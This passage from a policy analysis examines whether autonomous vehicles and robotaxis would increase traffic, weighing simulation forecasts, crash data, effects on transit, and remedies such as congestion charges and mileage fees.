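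For the higher estimate, the researchers assumed that half of solo car trips would be in shared AVs and that 40% of the fleet's miles would be empty. They concluded that empty trips would add 20% to car trips. But if 40% of a fleet's trips are empty, it makes 40 empty trips for every 60 with a passenger, so 50 occupied trips would add 33 empty ones, not 20. On their assumptions, the higher estimate for shared AVs should be even higher.

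The forecasts also leave out any effect of AVs on where people live and work. Circella and colleagues think that people would move further out and that even their higher estimates may therefore be too low.

### The same technology in other models

Other agencies made similar assumptions but got different results, some of which Circella and colleagues collected. The Atlanta Regional Commission, which plans the region's transport, also tried a 50% rise in capacity and a 50% cut in the burden of travel time, together with a 70% cut in running costs. Its largest forecast was a 23.9% rise in VMT. The average trip lengthened from 10 miles to 12. In California's lower estimate for private AVs, by contrast, the average car trip became slightly shorter, probably because many of the added car trips replaced short walks and bus rides.

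Fehr and Peers, a transport consultancy, tested automation in several kinds of model. With private AVs, VMT increased by about 5% to 65%. With half of the AVs shared, the increase ranged from 0% to 43%. These ranges show how much a forecast depends on both the model and the assumptions about AVs.

The models also differ in which input matters most. The California results depended mainly on cost. *Impacts of automated vehicles on travel behaviour and land use* (Soteropoulos, Berger and Ciari, 2018) reviewed 37 modelling studies and found that their results seemed particularly sensitive to the value of travel time, more than to road capacity or running cost. A reliable forecast would therefore need good evidence on how automation changes the value of travel time, but survey estimates range from a 41% fall to no fall.

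### Averages across studies

Most of the studies that Soteropoulos and colleagues reviewed found that AVs would increase VMT and draw people away from transit, walking and cycling, especially if households owned the vehicles. VMT rose by 15% to 59% in a future with many private AVs, according to Mobility Lab's *Private autonomous vehicles would be a disaster, comprehensive research finds* (2018). Shared AVs also increased VMT in many studies, but VMT fell if passengers were willing to share rides.

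A 2025 review of 48 studies found similar results but did not calculate an average. It reported increases of roughly 10% to 20% for cars whose drivers must be ready to take over, and possibly more than 50% for fully automated cars if governments do nothing. The lower range is based partly on Tesla owners' reports of their own driving, which are weak evidence of a change in total miles.

Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, civil engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington, combined the results of 26 studies in their 2026 meta-analysis, *Navigating the Future of Transportation*. VMT rose by 5.95% on average, or 5.3% with shared AVs and 6.9% with other AVs, according to Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*. If the overall figure is a weighted average of the other two, shared AVs received about three fifths of the weight.

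This is far below both the 15% to 59% range and the 60% increase in Sacramento, partly because the figures describe different things. The Sacramento figure is the change for households that had a chauffeur, while a regional forecast averages over everyone. If one household in ten had a private AV and drove 60% more, and nobody else changed, the region's VMT would rise by 6%. Many simulations also include congestion, which discourages some of the extra trips, and some leave out empty cars or new trips. In California, leaving out both lowered the estimate from 41.7% to 4.9%.

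Averaging also hides disagreement between scenarios. The eight estimates in the California table run from −20.6% to +41.7%, with a simple average of +7.1%. The average is 8.2% for private AVs and 5.9% for shared AVs. These averages are close to Naz and Mattingly's, but they come from a single model, and 7% would be a poor forecast from that model because half of the estimates assume a road charge that California does not have. Without those estimates, the average is 21.7%.

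An average over scenarios thus depends on how many of them the researchers chose to run with a charge, with pooled rides or with few AVs, and on whether a study that tests twenty scenarios counts twenty times as much as a study that tests one. Seven estimates of +20% and three of −27% would have the same average as ten estimates of +5.9%, but the first set would mean that policy determines whether traffic grows, and the second that policy hardly matters.

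Naz and Mattingly warn that the increase could exceed their average, with empty trips as much as doubling the miles a city's population drives in a day, according to Streetsblog USA in *Study: AVs Will Super-Charge VMT*. The article quotes Mattingly as saying that even the average increase would be "completely sufficient to break the road" at important intersections.

The Bureau of Public Roads formula supports the concern, though not its exact wording. On a busy road with fixed capacity, 6% more traffic increases each car's delay by about 26% and total delay by about a third, because more cars are delayed. The effect would be much smaller if most of the extra miles were driven at night or on empty roads.

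### Forecasts of less driving or less delay

Some simulations predict that automation would reduce traffic, usually because people share rides. In Gurumurthy and Kockelman's simulation, VMT fell by up to 39% in medium-sized cities where a robotaxi fleet matched passengers efficiently. Huang and colleagues simulated shared AVs that took people to and from transit stops, and VMT fell by about 3.6%. The Sacramento Area Council of Governments also forecast fewer vehicles on the road if automation, electric cars and sharing all caught on. In that forecast, paid ride services could provide up to 70% of trips and transit shrink to 0.2%.

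These results are possible, but they would require many more people to share rides than have done so with Uber and Lyft. A meta-analysis of robotaxi simulations found that, on average, the distance vehicles travelled rose by 23% compared with private cars, and by 6% when passengers shared.

Simulated fleets also drive a smaller share of their miles empty than real ones. The share was between 14% and 25% in several simulations, while Waymo's in California was 48% in the third quarter of 2026. To avoid adding traffic, a fleet that replaces private cars needs an average of 1.33 customers on its occupied miles if 25% of its miles are empty, and 1.92 if 48% are. Real fleets may improve, and a simulation of a large, mature service should not simply copy the record of a young one. But forecasts that pooling will cut traffic often depend on both more sharing and less empty driving than any American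 city has had.

Other optimistic forecasts rely on smoother traffic. In 2026 Southern Methodist University (SMU) publicised a study of Dallas-Fort Worth by the engineer Khaled Abdelghany, with Behruz Paschai and Abby Morgan. They ran 25 experiments in the region's planning model for 2045, with AVs making up 25%, 50% or 100% of cars. Traffic delay fell by 33% when every car was an AV, according to SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*. Letting the cars communicate with traffic signals added only a small benefit.

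The North Central Texas Council of Governments, which plans the region's transport, partly funded the study and developed the model. It has no obvious reason to favour AVs, unlike Waymo in the study of kerbside waiting. The assumptions matter more than the funding. SMU describes three sets of tests, which cover different shares of AVs on major roads, communication with traffic signals, and people and jobs moving outwards, but not extra trips, empty cars or passengers leaving transit.

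By the Bureau of Public Roads formula, only about 10% more capacity would cut delay by a third if traffic did not grow. If traffic then grew by 6%, Naz and Mattingly's average, each car's delay would be only 16% lower than without AVs, and growth of a little over 10% would cancel the improvement. The Dallas result can therefore accurately reflect smoother driving and still be a poor forecast of congestion. It is also compatible with a forecast of higher VMT. In California's lower estimate for private AVs, cars travelled 4.9% further but spent 0.8% less time on the road.

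The test in which people move out of the city is more relevant to the dilemma. According to SMU, total vehicle time on the road would fall by at least 19% if households and jobs gradually moved from the core of the four largest counties to the edges or to other cities. But commutes can shorten when jobs move out with people. It would be worse for the region if a household moved 20 miles further out while its jobs stayed in central Dallas.

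### Whether the assumptions produce the results

William Riggs of the University of San Francisco thinks that this kind of research exaggerates the growth in VMT. His *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (2026) classified the studies that Naz and Mattingly combined and found that they rely mainly on simulations, artificial populations and old travel surveys. Few use observed data on passengers, prices or how many people ride in each car, although a trade website had called them "empirical" in *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026). Most of the simulations assume that AVs make travel cheaper or less tiring, and Riggs argues that this assumption builds the rise in VMT into the results.

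The results of these simulations largely follow from their assumptions. In the example of the commuters, halving the weight on time in the car had to attract people from the train, because the formula allows no other response. Such a simulation can show what would follow if people found riding in an AV less tiring, including how far congestion would limit the effect, but it cannot be evidence that they do. Twenty-six such studies would not be 26 independent pieces of evidence if many of them took the value of travel time from the same few surveys.

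The forecasts are not necessarily too high. The chauffeur experiments, which did not assume a value of travel time, found a larger increase in travel than most simulations. Circella and colleagues left out house moves, which would probably add miles, and most simulated fleets drive empty less than Waymo's does. Assuming too much comfort makes a forecast too high, assuming too little empty driving makes it too low, and nobody has shown which error is larger.

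Riggs points to Waymo's record as a better guide because the company's share of empty miles has fallen since 2023. However, that share rose again in the third quarter of 2026, and the record cannot show what passengers would otherwise have done. It also excludes private AVs, which account for the largest increases in most forecasts.

Riggs proposes a minimum standard for operating data in future studies. This would improve estimates of empty miles and passengers per car fairly quickly. Other inputs will take longer to correct. Caltrans fitted the California model to a household survey from 2010 to 2012, before ride-hailing was common. It updates the model every five years but adds new data on travel behaviour only at every second update, so a change in how people use their cars could take a decade to reach the official forecasts.

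## Studies that weigh the benefits of extra travel against its costs

Extra travel is a collective loss only if it harms other people more than it benefits the travellers, which is the condition e > d in the Delaware game. Few studies quantify either the harm or the benefit. In *Automated vehicles and sustainability when considering rebound effects*, Letmathe and Paegert (2025) estimated the monetary costs for Germany and calculated how much traffic could grow before AVs left conditions no better than today's.

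### Room for more traffic in Germany

Letmathe and Paegert compared today's driving with private AVs and with shared AVs that carry one passenger at a time, in large cities and in rural small towns and villages. They assumed that all cars, including today's, are electric. The environmental costs they counted are noise, particles from wear, and the emissions from building the car and generating its electricity. The social costs are congestion and accidents. They also counted the time people spend travelling, parking and waiting for a shared car.

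The table applies their figures to a city, in euro cents per kilometre and without the time costs.

| | Today's car | Private AV |
|---|---|---|
| Building the car | 3.38 | 3.06 |
| Electricity supply | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| Particles | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Noise | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Congestion | 8.94 | 4.87 |
| Accidents | 4.37 | 2.19 |
| Total | 20.87 | 13.94 |

They assumed that automation halves accident costs and that smoother traffic cuts congestion costs by 28.25%. The paper gives 28.25% as the share of the cost that remains, but its results follow only if it is the size of the cut. They cut congestion costs by another 24% because people in private city AVs mind delay less. Each kilometre then costs a third less than today, so traffic could grow by 50% before the total cost returned to its present level (20.87 ÷ 13.94 = 1.50).

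| | Environmental and social costs only | Time costs only | All costs | Average forecast of traffic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AVs, city | 50% | 44% | 47% | 37% |
| Private AVs, rural | 43% | 33% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared AVs, city | 75% | 13% | 40% | 8% |
| Shared AVs, rural | 96% | −2% | 34% | 8% |

The last column is the mean of the forecasts that Letmathe and Paegert collected. Shared AVs do well on environmental and social costs, mainly because they need a tenth as many cars, but badly on time because passengers wait four or five minutes for each ride.

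The "time costs" column is a poor guide to the dilemma. It counts every extra hour of travel as a loss, although people take extra trips because they find them worth the time. The first column is closer to the harm that travellers do to others, and every forecast in the table falls within its limit. The higher Californian estimate for private AVs, 41.7%, is also within the limit, though only just in rural areas. The 60% increase among the chauffeured households in Sacramento exceeds it.

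However, Letmathe and Paegert kept the congestion cost of a kilometre the same as traffic grew. If that cost rose with the fourth power of traffic, as delay does in the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the room for growth in the city would shrink from 50% to about 16%. The average forecast for private AVs would then be more than twice the limit, while Naz and Mattingly's pooled estimate of 6% would still be well inside it. Lower congestion costs also account for nearly 60% of the saving per kilometre, and part of that saving depends on the assumption that everyone stuck in traffic is in an AV, although bus passengers would mind the delay as much as before.

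If traffic stayed under the limit, AVs would not have made conditions worse than today's, but people could still do better by coordinating. For example, if traffic in the city grew by only 10%, a new 10-kilometre trip would cost other people about €1.39, and someone who gained only 50 cents from it would still take it. Traffic could also pass the limit and leave people better off if the new trips were valuable enough. Letmathe and Paegert do not estimate what the new trips are worth, and they leave out urban sprawl, access for disabled people and the effect on public transport.

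### Energy use

One of the main environmental arguments for AVs is that they save energy, but extra travel could cancel the saving. Taiebat, Stolper and Xu (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Energy Use*, modelled a household that divides limited money and time between driving and everything else. They included fuel and time in the generalised cost of a mile, valuing time on work trips at the household's hourly wage and other travel time at half that wage.

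Estimates from 2017 survey data on 114,923 American households put the elasticity of vehicle miles traveled at −0.10 with respect to fuel cost, −0.40 with respect to time cost and −0.39 with respect to the two combined. The combined elasticity is a little weaker than the −0.5 assumed for the 20-mile commute, and would give 11% more travel in that example. Applying the time elasticity to the example's 35% cut in time cost would give 19% more.

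These elasticities come from comparing different households, not from tracking how one household responds when its costs change. People who drive long distances use motorways more, where each mile takes less time. Some of the link between low time costs per mile and high mileage may therefore exist because long trips are faster, and the true response to time costs could be weaker than estimated.

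Taiebat and colleagues then simulated private AVs that were 5% to 20% more fuel-efficient and cut the cost of travel time by up to 60%. Travel rose by 2% to 47%. With a 20% gain in fuel economy, a 38% fall in the cost of time cancelled the energy saving, and a larger fall raised energy use above its original level, which economists call "backfire". Their published elasticities put the tipping point nearer 34%. At that fuel economy, the 26% reduction in the Dutch survey for an office on wheels would leave some energy saving, but the 41% reduction that Kolarova and colleagues found for German commuters would cause backfire.

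In the model, richer households respond more to a cut in the time cost of driving, which makes up more of their total cost. The richest group's elasticity with respect to time cost is −0.47, against −0.29 for the poorest. A 32% cut in time costs would therefore cancel the energy saving in the richest group, while it would take a 50% cut in the poorest. The gains are even more unequal. The richest group's travel time costs nearly seven times as much per mile, and those households drive about 2.6 times as many miles, so the same percentage cut is worth roughly 18 times as many dollars to them. That ratio partly reflects the decision to value time by wages, and it doesn't account for a dollar mattering more to a poor household.

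In the Sacramento experiment, by contrast, mileage increased more for low-income households than for high-income ones. The two results may be compatible, because the model covers only existing drivers' own travel and leaves out empty trips, people who cannot drive, and households that struggle to share one car.

**Electric cars.** Electric fleets make this kind of backfire less harmful. In the German figures, supplying electricity accounts for only 8% of what a city car costs other people. Energy use would pass today's level once traffic had grown by about 21%. At 50% growth, the extra electricity would cost society 0.4 cents for every kilometre people drive now, while fewer accidents would still save 1.1 cents. Most cars on American roads still burn petrol, so the concern is more serious there. Electric cars are also cheap to run, which some Tesla owners in Hardman's interviews gave as a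 reason to drive further. The transit consultant Jarrett Walker (2016) argued in *Basics* that electric motors and automation might solve emissions and crashes, but more vehicle miles would still take up more space.

### What the extra miles are worth

Taiebat and colleagues' survey data also allow a rough comparison of d and e. The average household in their sample drove 16,254 miles in 482 hours a year. At their average of $19.56 an hour, the time cost 58 cents a mile. If an AV cut this by 26%, or 15 cents, a household with an elasticity of −0.4 would drive about 2,085 more miles a year.

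| | Per mile | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on miles the household already drove | 15 cents | $2,450 |
| Gain on new miles (rule of half) | 7.5 cents | $157 |
| Cost of the new miles to other people | 17.6 cents | $367 |

(The last row uses the U.S. Department of Transportation's values for congestion, crashes, noise and air pollution other than carbon.)

As with the 20-mile commute, the new miles do more harm to other people than good to the household, in this case more than twice as much. But the gain on existing travel is far larger than that harm. Most of the benefit of automation does not depend on travelling more, so people could in principle keep it while giving up the least valuable new trips.

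The $2,450 figure is probably too high because it applies the 26% to every trip, not just commutes. It also leaves out the longer queues that offset most of each owner's gain in van den Berg and Verhoef's model when there was no extra capacity.

This calculation leaves out people who cannot drive, who may gain far more per mile. The rule of half understates what a trip is worth to someone who had no practical way to make it before. For example, someone with poor eyesight might be willing to pay $20 for a five-mile trip to see a friend, but not the $25 that a taxi charges. A $12 robotaxi would give them a gain of $8. The ride would cost other people about $1.70, even if the car drove 9.6 miles in all, as a Waymo would at the rate of empty driving in the third quarter of 2026.

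The gains can also be large in rural areas, where extra traffic does little harm because few other people are on the road to be delayed. *Driverless Vehicles Should Replace the School Bus* (Miller and Riggs, 2026) describes a bus in Madison County, North Carolina, that in 2023 picked up its first high-school pupil at 4:51 a.m. and reached the school at 8:04. (This is the journalist Mike Riggs, not William Riggs.) The county has long routes and too few drivers, and several small driverless vehicles could shorten the ride by hours.

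Poverty is a harder barrier to travel for robotaxis to remove than disability. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, calls the picture "mixed" because an old used car may cost less than the same amount of travel by robotaxi. But some people cannot afford even an old car, and they may still be able to afford a single robotaxi ride.

### Fewer crashes per mile, more miles

Letmathe and Paegert's assumption that AVs halve accident costs now looks cautious, at least for Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares crashes reported by AV companies with police records for human drivers in the same areas and years. It includes only the company-reported crashes that the researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than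 human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The gap was almost as large when Waymo was compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have more safety technology.

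If private AVs matched the 68%, the room for traffic growth in the German city would rise from 50% to 59%. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the vehicles they studied, and a household's AV might come from a less careful manufacturer and get less maintenance.

Empty driving reduces the safety gain per ride. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger. At that ratio, a crash rate 68% lower per mile means about 39% fewer crashes per ride than if the passenger had driven. The result also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco. If the statewide ratio holds in San Francisco, a ride there involves about 25%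 more crashes than the same trip in the passenger's own car, or about 10% more at the second quarter's ratio. The Waymo ride is still safer than one in an Uber that drives 40% of its miles empty.

Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes in federal reports involved a car with nobody in it. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars, which reduce injuries without making passengers any safer, explain about 42% of the gap.

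### Whether robotaxis can replace transit

None of these calculations includes what people lose if transit declines. Some supporters of robotaxis see that decline as a saving. Fortune (2024) quoted Elon Musk as saying that buses will not be needed once Teslas drive themselves, because the cars will take people from door to door for about the price of a bus ticket. Earlier, Streetsblog USA (2016) reported a claim by the head of Inrix, a traffic data company, that Seattle's $53 billion light rail expansion could be obsolete by the time the region finished it.

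Marc Joffe, a visiting fellow at the California Policy Center, argues in the center's *Transit Tax Advocates Downplay Driverless Options* that transit saves road space only when its vehicles are reasonably full, and that many Californian bus systems carry fewer than 20 passengers per hour of service. Waymo's and Zoox's cars can already hold four people, and Joffe expects shared rides and competition to lower fares. In an opinion piece for The Voice of San Francisco, Joffe adds that drivers' pay and benefits make up most of the cost of running transit. Joffe argues that it would often be cheaper for a city to subsidise Waymo rides for low-income residents than to run large buses with few passengers, and that robotaxis would also let older people stay independent without driving dangerously.

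Walker replied to this kind of argument in September 2026 in *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument*. Walker (2026) writes that the main problem in dense cities is sharing limited space, and that an automated car uses as much of it as any other car. Walker extends the point to suburbs, where local streets may flow freely but motorways clog if they are the only way to travel long distances.

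Joffe's own figures support Walker's argument about road space. If 20 people an hour board a bus and each rides for 20 minutes, the bus carries about seven people at a time. Waymo's cars carry about 0.75 people for each mile they drive, so they would have to drive about nine miles to move those seven people one mile. The bus would drive only one mile, taking up the space of two or three cars. Robotaxis would roughly match the bus if they carried three passengers at a time and ran empty for only a quarter of their miles, which no American service has come close to doing.

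The extra road space that robotaxis take up matters less on quiet roads. Walker accepted in 2016 that more driving may be fine in low-density and rural areas, and *Regulating Robotaxis* likewise considers robotaxis most promising as an alternative to suburban and rural transit with few riders and long waits. But Walker points out that small cities and rural areas seem likely to get robotaxis last, because the companies want the heavy use that only big cities offer. Robotaxis are therefore arriving first in big cities, where they are the worst substitute for transit.

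Price is the other point of dispute. Waymo costs about the same as Uber and Lyft or slightly more, according to Walker, who also cites an estimate of $0.66 a mile for a future Tesla robotaxi in New York, compared with $0.34 for the city's transit. Joffe's subsidies could close that gap for riders, but the city would pay the difference. Nobody knows how far fares will fall. Walker (2025) acknowledged in *Should We Let Public Transit Die?* that fully driverless vehicles are the only car-based technology that could change the economics, because labour is most of the cost of carrying passengers. Removing the driver would also make buses cheaper to run, and Joffe wants California to follow Singapore in adopting driverless ones.

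People who lose their bus service and cannot afford a robotaxi may add to traffic. Walker notes that some buy cars because they have no alternative, and others get lifts. A parent who makes two round trips a day to take a child to and from school drives twice as far as the child would alone. Others may lose access to jobs, which also harms their employers. These costs belong in e, but neither Letmathe and Paegert nor the U.S. Department of Transportation's values per mile include them.

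How large these costs become depends partly on whether taxpayers cover transit's deficits. In an opinion piece, Joffe urged San Francisco to consider driverless vehicles instead of new taxes. In November 2026, voters in five Bay Area counties approved a sales tax for transit anyway, and the head of BART, the regional rail system, said the service cuts it had warned of would not happen (Rasmus, 2026, *BART General Manager*). Voters across the country passed 22 of that month's 27 transit ballot measures (Chinn, 2026, *Bay Area transit election wins reflect national support for transit funding*). In the region where Waymo has the most cars, voters have for now prevented service cuts that could turn a loss of riders into a cycle of further cuts and losses.

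## Evidence on tolls, mileage fees and other coordinated rules

The Bay Area's sales tax pays for trains and buses but does not change the cost of driving. In the Delaware game, a traveller who switches to a CAV gains 1.7 and has no reason to consider the combined 2.7 that the other nine lose. Economists' usual remedy, which goes back to Pigou, is to charge each person the cost they impose on others. If every CAV trip carries a charge of 2.7, switching leaves a traveller 1 worse off whatever the others do, so all ten abstain and each gets 4 instead of 3.

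In that outcome, the charge deters everyone from using CAVs, so nobody pays it. With a charge of 1.5, all ten would still use CAVs, and each would end up with 1.5 until the city returned the money.

When travellers gain different amounts from using a CAV, some pay the charge. Suppose two of the ten gain 5, perhaps because they live far from a station, while the other eight still gain 2. With a charge of 2.7, only those two use CAVs.

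| | Each of the two | Each of the other eight | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge, so everyone uses a CAV | 6.00 | 3.00 | 36.0 |
| Charge of 2.7, money wasted | 5.70 | 3.40 | 38.6 |
| Charge of 2.7, money shared equally | 6.24 | 3.94 | 44.0 |

The two people who pay are worse off than they would be without the charge unless the city returns the money or spends it on something they value, in which case all ten people gain.

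Based on U.S. Department of Transportation values, driving on real roads has an estimated external cost of 17.6 cents a mile, excluding carbon. But one more car can cause 25 cents' worth of delay on a half-empty road and $20 worth on an overloaded one, so an accurate charge would vary by place and time.

### Asking travellers what a trip is worth

Under a charge, travellers judge for themselves whether a trip is worth the price, so the city only needs to know how much harm the trip does. A planner who assigns people to cars and trains also needs to know how much each person values the trip, and people can gain by exaggerating that value. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by answering honestly.

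Suppose a planner has one place left in a CAV. One traveller would pay $10 to have it instead of a train seat, and another would pay $6. The planner gives the place to the first traveller and charges $6, which is what the second loses by missing it. The first traveller cannot lower the price by understating the place's value, because the price depends on the second traveller's report. The second could win only by claiming more than $10, and would then pay $10 for something worth $6 to them.

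In *Socioeconomic Impact of Emerging Mobility Markets and Implementation Strategies*, Chremos and Malikopoulos apply this rule to a city. Travellers request trips through an app and report how much each trip is worth to them, allowing for delay. A central computer assigns them to shared CAVs, buses and trains within the capacity of each, and each traveller pays for the loss their presence causes everyone else. In the ten-person game, that payment would again be 2.7. Such payments could be too low to keep the services running, so the design adds a minimum based on operating costs. Chremos and Malikopoulos show that travellers do best by reporting honestly and that nobody loses by taking part.

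The second guarantee only compares the assigned trip with no trip at all, but someone with a private AV has a better alternative. In the ten-person game, a traveller who ignored the planner while the other nine abstained would get 5.7 instead of 4, so the city would also have to charge people outside the scheme. Malikopoulos later defined a stricter condition, in which travellers can refuse the planner's recommendation and take their own car, but left it to future research to show that the system meets it. That version also treats preferences as fixed, so the computer has to recalculate whenever they change.

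Chremos and Malikopoulos (2020), in *Social Resource Allocation in a Mobility System with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, had earlier designed tolls for travellers whose routes are already fixed. Each traveller reports a preferred travel time on each road and a price they would pay for it. Every traveller on a road has an equal share of its capacity. Travellers pay for any capacity they use beyond their share and receive money for any they leave unused, at a price set by the other travellers' reports. If ten people share a road with 100 units of capacity and the price is $0.50 a unit, someone who uses 14 units pays $2 and someone who uses 6 receives $2. The payments add up to zero, and Chremos and Malikopoulos argue that every equilibrium divides travel time in the best way.

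Under their assumptions, however, these tolls are hardly needed. Travellers always prefer a shorter trip, and capacity is a ceiling on the total time they spend on a road. The best division therefore gives everyone the travel time of an empty road, so there is no need to charge for capacity. If even those times add up to more than the ceiling, the problem has no solution, because the manager cannot move anyone to a train. The design does not cover the choice at issue in the social-mobility dilemma, which is whether to travel by car at all.

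### New York's congestion charge

Neither design has been put into practice, but New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since 5 January 2025. Drivers of passenger cars pay $9 a day if they enter in the daytime and 75% less if they enter at night. The fee is $0.75 for each taxi ride and $1.50 for each Uber or Lyft ride.

In the first year of the charge, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11%, according to *ICYMI* (2026) from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). The MTA also reports that vehicle miles traveled (VMT) inside the zone fell by 7.1% and that weekday speeds rose by 4% compared with 2024. It runs the city's subway and buses and spends the proceeds of the charge, so it has an interest in presenting the results favorably.

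A comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the charge from other changes. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other large American cities. They estimate that the charge raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The gain fell from 15% in the first four months to 10% afterwards, which they attribute to some drivers returning once they learned that the roads were faster. Unlike the benefit of a wider road, the gain did not disappear, because returning drivers still had to pay. If both this estimate and the MTA's are right, speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the charge.

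Other measures agree less well. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) estimates that the charge cut traffic in the zone by 40%, but notes that the true figure may be closer to the 20% measured in Stockholm. It compares the zone with the rest of Manhattan, so drivers who shifted there would make the fall look larger than it was. It also finds that some drivers moved to crossings without a toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that even fewer vehicles were entering the zone by autumn 2026 than in the first year, yet the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds had fallen. Entry counts leave out what vehicles do inside the zone, which would matter more for robotaxis that drive around between rides.

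The MTA reports that subway trips into Manhattan's congestion relief zone rose by 9%, express bus trips by 7.8% and local bus trips by 8.4%. Regional transit ridership in the last quarter of 2025 was only 1.1% higher than a year earlier, according to METRO Magazine's *Manhattan Congestion Relief Zone Sees Traffic Reduction* (2026). These figures are compatible because most of the region's trips do not enter the zone. But ridership was still recovering from the pandemic, and *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) stresses that the test is whether it grew by more than that recovery would explain. The congestion charge raised over $550 million in its first year, which supports $15 billion of investment in transit.

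The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% fall in fine-particle pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues found no detectable change. Warren (2026) reported in *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* that the city's health department found only minor effects, and no increase in pollution along the motorways where opponents had expected diverted lorries. Reducing delay is therefore a much better-supported reason for the charge than reducing pollution.

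For most drivers who pay New York's $9 congestion charge, the time saved is worth far less than $9. Before the charge, the average trip to the zone took 36 minutes, according to Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*. They later estimated that trips into the zone became 3.7% faster and trips out 6.2% faster. If the trip home also takes 36 minutes, a commuter saves about 3.4 minutes a day, worth $1.13 at $20 an hour. Drivers who never enter the zone get most of the total benefit to drivers because they make many more trips, each slightly faster. The charge can therefore raise total welfare while leaving the people who pay it worse off, unless they value what the MTA does with the money.

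Stockholm's older charge reduced traffic by about as much as New York's may have. Support among residents rose from 36% before it began to 66% a year later. London's charge, which began in 2003, also cut traffic in the centre, along with pollution and accidents. Evidence on neighbouring roads is mixed. Traffic fell on the roads leading into central London, but Milan's charge increased traffic on some alternative routes.

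New York's drivers still have to drive, so their response is only a rough guide to what AV owners would do. In the 20-mile commute example, automation is worth $4.67 a trip, or $9.34 for the round trip, so a $9 charge would offset nearly all of the gain from a commute into the zone. But it would not discourage owners from sending their cars home to avoid parking. The charge applies once a day, so a car could leave empty in the morning and return empty in the evening at no extra charge.

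### Charges by the mile

A mileage fee would apply to those empty trips. Nair, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy*, simulated a fee of 6 cents a mile on vehicles in the Chicago area. VMT in 2045 was 2.9% lower than without the fee. Unlike California's forecasts, the simulation includes where people choose to live and work. With the fee, homes and jobs moved towards the centre, and in several counties this accounted for more than one percentage point of the change in travel. In the same model, a large increase in working from home cut VMT by 12.5%.

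The six-cent fee is only about a third of the average external cost of a mile. It adds $1.20 to the 20-mile commute, a quarter of what automation is worth to that commuter. Drivers in the model also respond weakly to the fee. If running a car costs 30 cents a mile, the fee raises that by 20%, so the 2.9% fall in VMT implies an elasticity of about −0.15. With California's elasticity of −0.4, the same fee would cut VMT by about 7%. The simulation does not address AVs specifically.

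*Congestion Pricing in a World of Self-driving vehicles* (2018) compares charges on particular congested roads with charges by distance and by travel time in Austin, Texas. All of them cut traffic and delay. Charges on particular roads worked better with today's cars or mainly private AVs, while distance and time charges worked better with mainly shared AVs. The largest gain was only $0.63 per person per day, and only some of the charges produced a sizeable gain after careful compensation. Austin's poor transit was one reason. Drivers had few alternatives, especially for trips over five kilometres, so a charge in a city like that mostly makes people pay for trips they will take anyway.

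### Which rule affects which miles

| Rule | What it acts on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat mileage fee | Longer trips, extra trips and empty miles | The difference between a jammed road and a clear one |
| Fee on empty miles | Cars sent home, and robotaxis driving between rides | Extra travel with someone on board |
| Congestion charge | Car trips into busy places, including those that replace a train | Trips elsewhere, and repeat entries if the charge is daily |
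| Curb rules | Where cars wait | All travel with passengers |
| Pooling incentives | The number of vehicles needed to carry passengers | Empty miles, and riders drawn away from transit |
| Transit funding | Service cuts after riders leave | Growth in trips that transit never carried |

The commuter who sends the car 40 empty miles home and back saves money wherever parking costs more than $12. A fee of 17.6 cents a mile would raise the break-even point to $19.04, and Chicago's 6 cents would raise it to $14.40. A fee on empty miles alone would have the same effect on this decision while sparing people who cannot drive, whose trips may be among the most valuable. But it would leave the commuter free to move 10 miles further out. It would also require proof that nobody was on board. California's robotaxi companies already report their empty miles, but there is no such record for private cars.

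A fee on every mile gives robotaxi companies an incentive to drive fewer miles without passengers, which a fixed fee per ride does not. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's vehicles drove 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, so a fee of 17.6 cents per mile would have come to 34 cents per occupied mile. Returning to the second quarter's ratio would have saved the company about 4 cents per occupied mile.

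The other rules are riskier when used alone. In the San Francisco simulation, a ban on waiting at the curb increased the fleet's mileage by 60%. Cheaper shared rides can draw people away from buses, as Naumov and colleagues warned. A mileage fee encourages pooling without that problem, because two strangers who share a car split the fee while a bus passenger pays almost none of it. Transit funding doesn't take cars off the road by itself, but it gives people who drive less because of a charge another way to travel.

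### What governments and companies have done

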